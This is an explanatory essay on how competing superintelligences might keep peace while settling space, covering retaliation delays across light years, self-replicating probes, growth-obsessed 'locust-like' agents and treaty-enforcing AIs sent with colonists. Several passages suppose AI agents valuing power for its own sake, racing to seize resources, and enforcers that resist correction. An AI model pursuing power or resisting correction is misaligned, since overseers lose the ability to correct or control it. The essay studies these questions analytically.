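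Safe improvements may also help people influence superintelligences they cannot predict. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who must choose which of several games a group of agents will play. Each game may have many equilibria, so it is unclear which game would turn out better. But the chooser can sometimes reasonably assume that each outcome of one game corresponds to an outcome of another, as in the rows of the table above. If every outcome in the second game is at least as good as its counterpart in the first, the second game is the safer choice. A government could use this reasoning to choose between sets of bargaining rules, even if it had no idea what the superintelligences would demand.

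### Retaliation across light years

Retaliation deters less when it takes longer to arrive. Suppose an agent discounts the future by 1% a year, so it values a gain 69 years away about half as much as the same gain now. In the standard game, retaliation deters only if the next round counts at least half as much as the current one. Retaliation alone therefore stops deterring this agent once a reply takes longer than about 69 years, because it would enjoy the gains from attacking for too long before being punished.

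This matters between stars, where news of an attack on a neighbour's outpost travels to the neighbour's home at the speed of light. The home can be up to 34 light years from the outpost if the neighbour replies with a beam that travels equally fast, or up to 23 light years if it sends a fleet at half that speed. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across.

With ten powers, deterrence fails even sooner. Seven retaliators that together inflict a total loss of 35 can deter an agent from taking 30 today only if they respond within about 15 years. If all nine other powers retaliated, they would have about 40 years to respond.

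Superintelligences might be much more patient than this, since they needn't die and the resources at stake could last for billions of years. At a discount of 0.1% a year, retaliation in the standard game could take almost 700 years and still deter an attack. Deterring an attack on the other side of the galaxy, with a round trip of 200,000 years, would require an annual discount below about 0.00035%. But the discount also depends on the chance that retaliation never comes. If there were a one in 100,000 chance each year that the victim's allies would lose interest, the chance that they still cared after 200,000 years would be only 14%.

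Distance makes violations harder to detect and punish. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a forum post on Bostrom's draft, points out that civilisations might meet only at the edges of the regions they control, unable to verify what happens deep inside them. A rule against sending probes across a border could survive this, but a limit on weapons research probably could not. Enforcing a treaty might also take millennia, which favours either small communities of a few stars or very simple rules that can last across large distances.

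The powers could keep the peace without punishing anyone if attacks seldom succeeded. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds them at the start could in principle keep them forever, except for any they trade or give away. One commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. An attacker must send forces across enormous distances, while a defender that arrived first can protect itself with a small fraction of its resources. A major counterargument, the commenter says, is that the most efficient structures for collecting energy may be too large to dodge an incoming projectile, so a defender might have to use less productive ones.

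### Splinter groups and police probes

Even if most superintelligences were content with what they had, the ones that weren't might end up with most of the universe. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. If each probe carried a 30-gram replicator, collectors around the sun could gather enough energy to launch them all in six hours or less. The probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and more than 4 billion at 99% of it.

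Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why people see no sign of aliens, and they object to the suggestion that advanced civilisations would choose to stay at home. That preference would have to be shared by everyone able to expand, or at least by everyone able to stop the rest. A faction that controlled only a millionth of the sun's energy could gather six hours of the sun's full output in under 700 years. If one faction in a thousand wanted to expand and the other 999 did nothing, selection would favour the one that expanded, and its descendants would hold nearly all the distant galaxies.

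Some factions might leave only to escape a dominant power. Because the universe is expanding, a group that left fast enough for a distant galaxy could get too far ahead for any pursuer to catch. The dominant power could prevent this by getting there first, and might fill most of the universe with "police probes" even if it had no other use for the space. It might also fear that someone else would claim the galaxies and use them against it. Armstrong and Sandberg note that each side's defensive measures look like an attack to the other, so each lowers its own risk by moving first. Factions that would peacefully stay at home could therefore end up in the same race as factions that want to expand.

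Armstrong and Sandberg's work also gives a reason to expect less conflict. Robin Hanson argued that a civilisation spreading from star to star would evolve towards expanding as fast as possible and leaving nothing behind, because the fastest colonies would found the most new ones. That process needs many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to distant galaxies, and at one extreme every colony is at most two steps from the original civilisation, so values would have little chance to drift through repeated founding. The colonies could still change during the billions of years after they arrived, although a digital colony could compare itself with a stored original. Selection among factions before launch would also remain, because it requires only one generation.

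### Values that compete too well

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, describes a more difficult kind of rival, "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip-maker wants resources for paperclips, so it has a reason to negotiate rather than waste them in a race. A locust-like agent might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If the next galaxy were 10 million light years away and the agent would otherwise travel at 80% of the speed of light, it would arrive about 124,000 years earlier (ignoring the expansion of the universe). An agent that wanted to use its galaxy for orchids wouldn't burn it to arrive sooner, so it might lose the race.

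Carlsmith is optimistic that advanced agents could avoid many races that are bad for all of them, because each would welcome a way to stop. But locust-like agents want what the others regard as waste, so they would enjoy an arms race and wouldn't want to stop it. Safe Pareto improvements wouldn't help either, because there is no shared loss to reduce.

Threats might still work on locust-like agents. Among the ten powers, such an agent could gain 30 units of resources by attacking but would lose 35 if seven others retaliated, and it cares about resources as much as anyone. A strong population could therefore deter it from attacking, even if nobody could persuade it to conserve its own territory. But deterrence wouldn't prevent it from winning a race for unclaimed galaxies, and if defence has the advantage in space, the others couldn't then remove it.

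Such agents might never exist. Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to choose the most troublesome values imaginable, and that the process that produces real competitors may not give them such values. He also doubts that agents can be placed in a single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But he thinks an agent that starts to value power for its own sake may have an advantage over one that doesn't, so less extreme versions of these agents could arise gradually.

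Carlsmith proposes limiting the competition, for instance by forbidding the creation of locust-like agents or restricting expansion and military power. He believes the best futures would require many such limits, but he finds this frightening. A population with enough control to prevent dangerous newcomers could also suppress harmless ones, and might stop learning and changing altogether. The commenter who thinks defence has the advantage considers locust-like agents a smaller problem, and estimates that ignoring them would reduce the future's value by about 20%.

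### Binding colonists before they leave

The best time to agree on limits may be before anyone leaves the solar system. While all the superintelligences are still there, messages between them take hours at most, so they can watch one another and retaliate quickly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying the widespread settlement of space and restricting early grabs for its resources. A country or company that captured a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun could outgrow and dominate its rivals without a war. In the case of the ten powers, such growth could raise one power's gain from an attack well above any loss the others could inflict.

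An early agreement could bind later colonists if it travelled with them. The treaty might require every probe to carry an enforcer whose goal was to uphold it, and a stored original of the enforcer for checking its successors, as in Forethought's treaty between countries. The enforcer would already be present when a colony broke the rules, so nobody would have to wait centuries for a reply. Only one or two steps would separate the first launch from the last colony, so there would be few chances for a copying error. The *Vulnerable Universe* post suggests sending the same AI to every star and updating it from a central location. This would make the colonies more predictable, but a corrupt or mistaken centre could mislead all of them.

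The agreement would have to cover every launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest rocket-powered probe weighs 5 kilograms, so a faction might be able to send one secretly, and once launched, it might be impossible to catch. Defences at the destination could turn the probe away, but only if the signatories got there first.

A single violation could be fatal if physics permits certain weapons. The *Vulnerable Universe* post lists four especially worrying dangers, including vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No one would be left to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would not deter an agent that was reckless or wanted this outcome. If a million independent colonies each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of triggering such a collapse, the chance that at least one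 would do so within a century would be about 63%. Nobody knows whether such a collapse is possible. The post estimates a 20% to 70% chance that some danger of this general kind is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation.

An early agreement could also lock in a mistake, because enforcers that resist corruption may also resist correction. The signatories could reduce this risk by giving the treaty an end date or a procedure for changing it, and Forethought notes that treaties enforced by AI needn't last forever. But a colony could exploit any such procedure, and colonies thousands of light years apart would find it hard to vote on changes.

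Finally, the superintelligences would have to agree to divide the galaxies while their prospects were still similar. Ten powers with similar prospects might each prefer a guaranteed tenth of the galaxies to a wasteful race for all of them. A power that already had the fastest probes would expect to win that race, so it would have reason to refuse, just as a country that expects to win a war has reason to refuse a settlement.
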